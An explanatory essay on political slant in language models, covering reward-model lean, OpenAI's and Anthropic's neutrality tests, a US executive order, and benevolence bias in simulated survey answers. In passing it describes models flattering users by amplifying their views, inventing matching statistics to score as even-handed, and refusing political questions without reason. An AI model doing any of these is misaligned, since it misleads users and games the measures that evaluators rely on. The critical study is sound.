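The results by topic suggest that greater accuracy can't fully explain why the left-leaning statements received higher rewards. The models trained for truth gave higher rewards to the left-leaning side on labour unions, by about 0.23 units, and to the right-leaning side on the death penalty, by about 0.15. Whether execution is just depends largely on values, so facts from a science quiz should not favour either answer.

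Style might also explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a model might learn to penalise those words. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that uses only short sequences of words. Its lean resembled the neural networks' lean on the generated facts but not on the other three collections, so style probably explains only part of the effect.

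The lean could also come from pretraining. All 12 combinations used Pythia, so they are not 12 independent pieces of evidence. Christian, Thompson and colleagues later found that reward models inherit preferences from their base models, which makes this explanation more plausible. But Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which base models tended to lean further right before fine-tuning. The test may also have contributed, because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides' statements and may have written more convincing ones for the left.

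Fulay and colleagues leave open why left-leaning statements scored higher, but the cause matters for developers. If those statements contained fewer factual errors, forcing left- and right-leaning statements to have equal average scores would reward some of the errors in the right-leaning ones. If the gap came from style or pretraining, developers could remove it without making the model less accurate.

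### How do developers measure slant?

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that words each question in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model checks each response for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to discuss politics without good reason.

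Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of opposing requests, such as asking for an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy and another for the Republicans'. The main score is the percentage of pairs in which the two responses are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The test separately measures refusals and how often responses acknowledge opposing views.

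| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 500 prompts on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics |
| What changes | The slant and emotional charge of a question | The side that the user wants help with |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main kind of neutrality | Silence on disputed values, with balanced coverage | Equal treatment |

OpenAI's test counts it as bias when a model states its own opinions, and also when it refuses to answer without justification. The test penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so it doesn't demand equal weight for every claim, but OpenAI has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, Edwards (2025) argues that the details of the test don't match the company's talk of objectivity. At least one of the five faults,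 amplifying the user's view, has more to do with flattery than with the model's own politics.

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 for political bias on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. Anthropic found that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar and the bias occurs only in those conversations, the rate within them could be up to about 0.17%.

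Charged liberal prompts affected the OpenAI models more than charged conservative ones. However, the paired prompts are not exact opposites. One liberal prompt asks why the country funds "racist border militarization", while its conservative counterpart asks why the country doesn't use the military to secure the border. The difference in results may come from the wording as well as the models.

In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A Claude model did the grading, which is a weakness in a test that includes other Claude models, but GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar test. The model graders sometimes disagreed about what equal treatment requires. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias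 in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

A model could score well by inventing equally impressive statistics for both parties, so a high score does not show that the answers are accurate. The grader also looks for similarly strong evidence on both sides, which suits a debate about values. But if one side relies on a claim that the evidence refutes, a model could lose points for accurately reporting that that side has the weaker case.

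Later Claude models have scored slightly higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October 2026 Anthropic reported 99% for three newer models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). This machine-run website also tested two of the three, using a different design and a judge from outside Anthropic, and found them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Thirty-six pairs are too few to distinguish 99% from the earlier scores, since a model with a true rate of 94% would pass all 36 about one time in nine. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) gives no new scores and refers to the 2025 test.

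Outside tests have been less favorable than the developers' own. Wulfsohn (2026), in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, reports that The Washington Post found a left-leaning bias in ChatGPT 80% of the time and left-leaning biases of varying degrees in Claude and Grok. This need not contradict the developers' results, because a model might help both sides equally well and still lean left when it answers a single question. We would also need to know how many of the questions were factual and which answers were correct to interpret a count of left-leaning answers.

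Users' impressions are another possible measure. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models, and trusted many models more after researchers prompted the models to be more neutral. Such ratings can help identify which users a model alienates. But if many people see an accurate answer about the climate as left-wing, making it seem neutral could make it less accurate.

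### Can a government demand both truth and neutrality?

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the AI systems that US federal agencies may buy. It called for suppliers to provide systems that are both truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Fortune (2025) reports that the order barred agencies from buying systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", and named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as threats to reliable AI.

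Suppliers can be both accurate and neutral if neutrality means equal treatment or silence on disputed values, but not if it means giving every claim equal weight. Under the first definition, they can avoid sacrificing accuracy to an ideology, which in Phillips-Brown's terms means letting an external value override the system's aim. If reward models trained for truth lean left, as they did in Fulay and colleagues' experiment, a supplier could pass a test of accuracy but fail one of political balance, and the agency would have to decide which test was measuring the wrong thing.

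Naming one set of ideas as a threat also makes the order itself less neutral. A model might sacrifice accuracy to nationalism or to a company's commercial interests just as easily as to a diversity policy. When Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazis, the objection that the pictures were historically wrong would have applied whatever ideology had led to them.

The political pressure is also a reason to check developers' own results. Fortune connects Anthropic's publication of its test to the administration's campaign against "woke AI", although Anthropic says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. A company that wants to look neutral to a powerful customer has an incentive to choose a measure it does well on. Anthropic reduced this problem by publishing its prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat or change the test.

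### Kinder than the public

A model can treat both parties equally and still misrepresent what people think. Social scientists increasingly use language models to simulate survey respondents by describing a person and asking the model to answer as that person would. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such answers with those of real people on 406 questions, mostly from three large surveys of values and political opinion. The models tended to choose kinder, safer and more socially approved answers than people did.

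The researchers ordered each question's N options from least to most benevolent and gave option i a value of i/N. If F_i is the share of simulated answers that choose option i, and G_i is the share of real answers, then

benevolence bias = sum over all options of (i/N) × (F_i − G_i)

The average bias was 0.027, but it was larger for social desirability (presenting oneself well), at 0.059, and for aversion to harm, at 0.066. The text describes 18 models while the table of results lists 23, but averaging all 23 gives similar results, 0.062 and 0.068.

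These numbers look small partly because of the scale. On a question with two options, the values are 1/2 and 1, so a bias of 0.066 means about 13% of the answers have moved to the kinder option. If 45% of people would choose that option, the simulation would give about 58% and predict the wrong majority.

Within the Qwen3 family, the bias grew with model size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. But across families, more capable models had a slightly smaller bias, though capability explained only about 16% of the variation. Turning on reasoning reduced but did not remove the bias in all three models that Li and colleagues tested this way.

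Post-training seems to be the main source of the bias. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found a larger bias in the tuned version at four of the five sizes. This fits what developers reward. If someone asks for help replying to a rude neighbour, a calm and considerate suggestion is usually more useful than an insult. Kindness can therefore be part of an assistant's aim, but it makes a model less accurate when a researcher uses it to simulate a survey and estimate how many people would send the insult.

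The error persisted when Li and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to make the simulated people selfish, antisocial and tolerant of harm. The three models they tested still gave answers at least as benevolent as the ordinary public's on social desirability, helpfulness and harm aversion. Researchers who use such simulations to study prejudice or support for violence could therefore miss the people they most need to understand. Asking a model to predict a person's answer produced less bias than asking it to play that person, but the answers were still too kind.

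Li and colleagues propose a correction that requires no retraining. They ask the model the same question twice, once with the description of the person and once as an unspecified "survey respondent", then calculate

corrected probability ∝ probability with the description / (probability without it)^α

Suppose the model gives the kinder of two answers a probability of 70% with the description and 80% without it. The corrected probability is about 54% with α at 0.5 and about 37% with α at 1. In the experiments, an α of about 0.5 brought the results close to those of real people, while an α of 1 sometimes overcorrected.

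Overcorrection is unsurprising because the model's default answer contains information as well as bias. If most people prefer the kinder option, a default that favors it reflects an accurate base rate, and dividing by the whole default removes that information too. Li and colleagues could tell that an α of 0.5 worked because they already had the human answers. For a new question, a researcher could ask a small sample of people and choose the α that best matches their answers.
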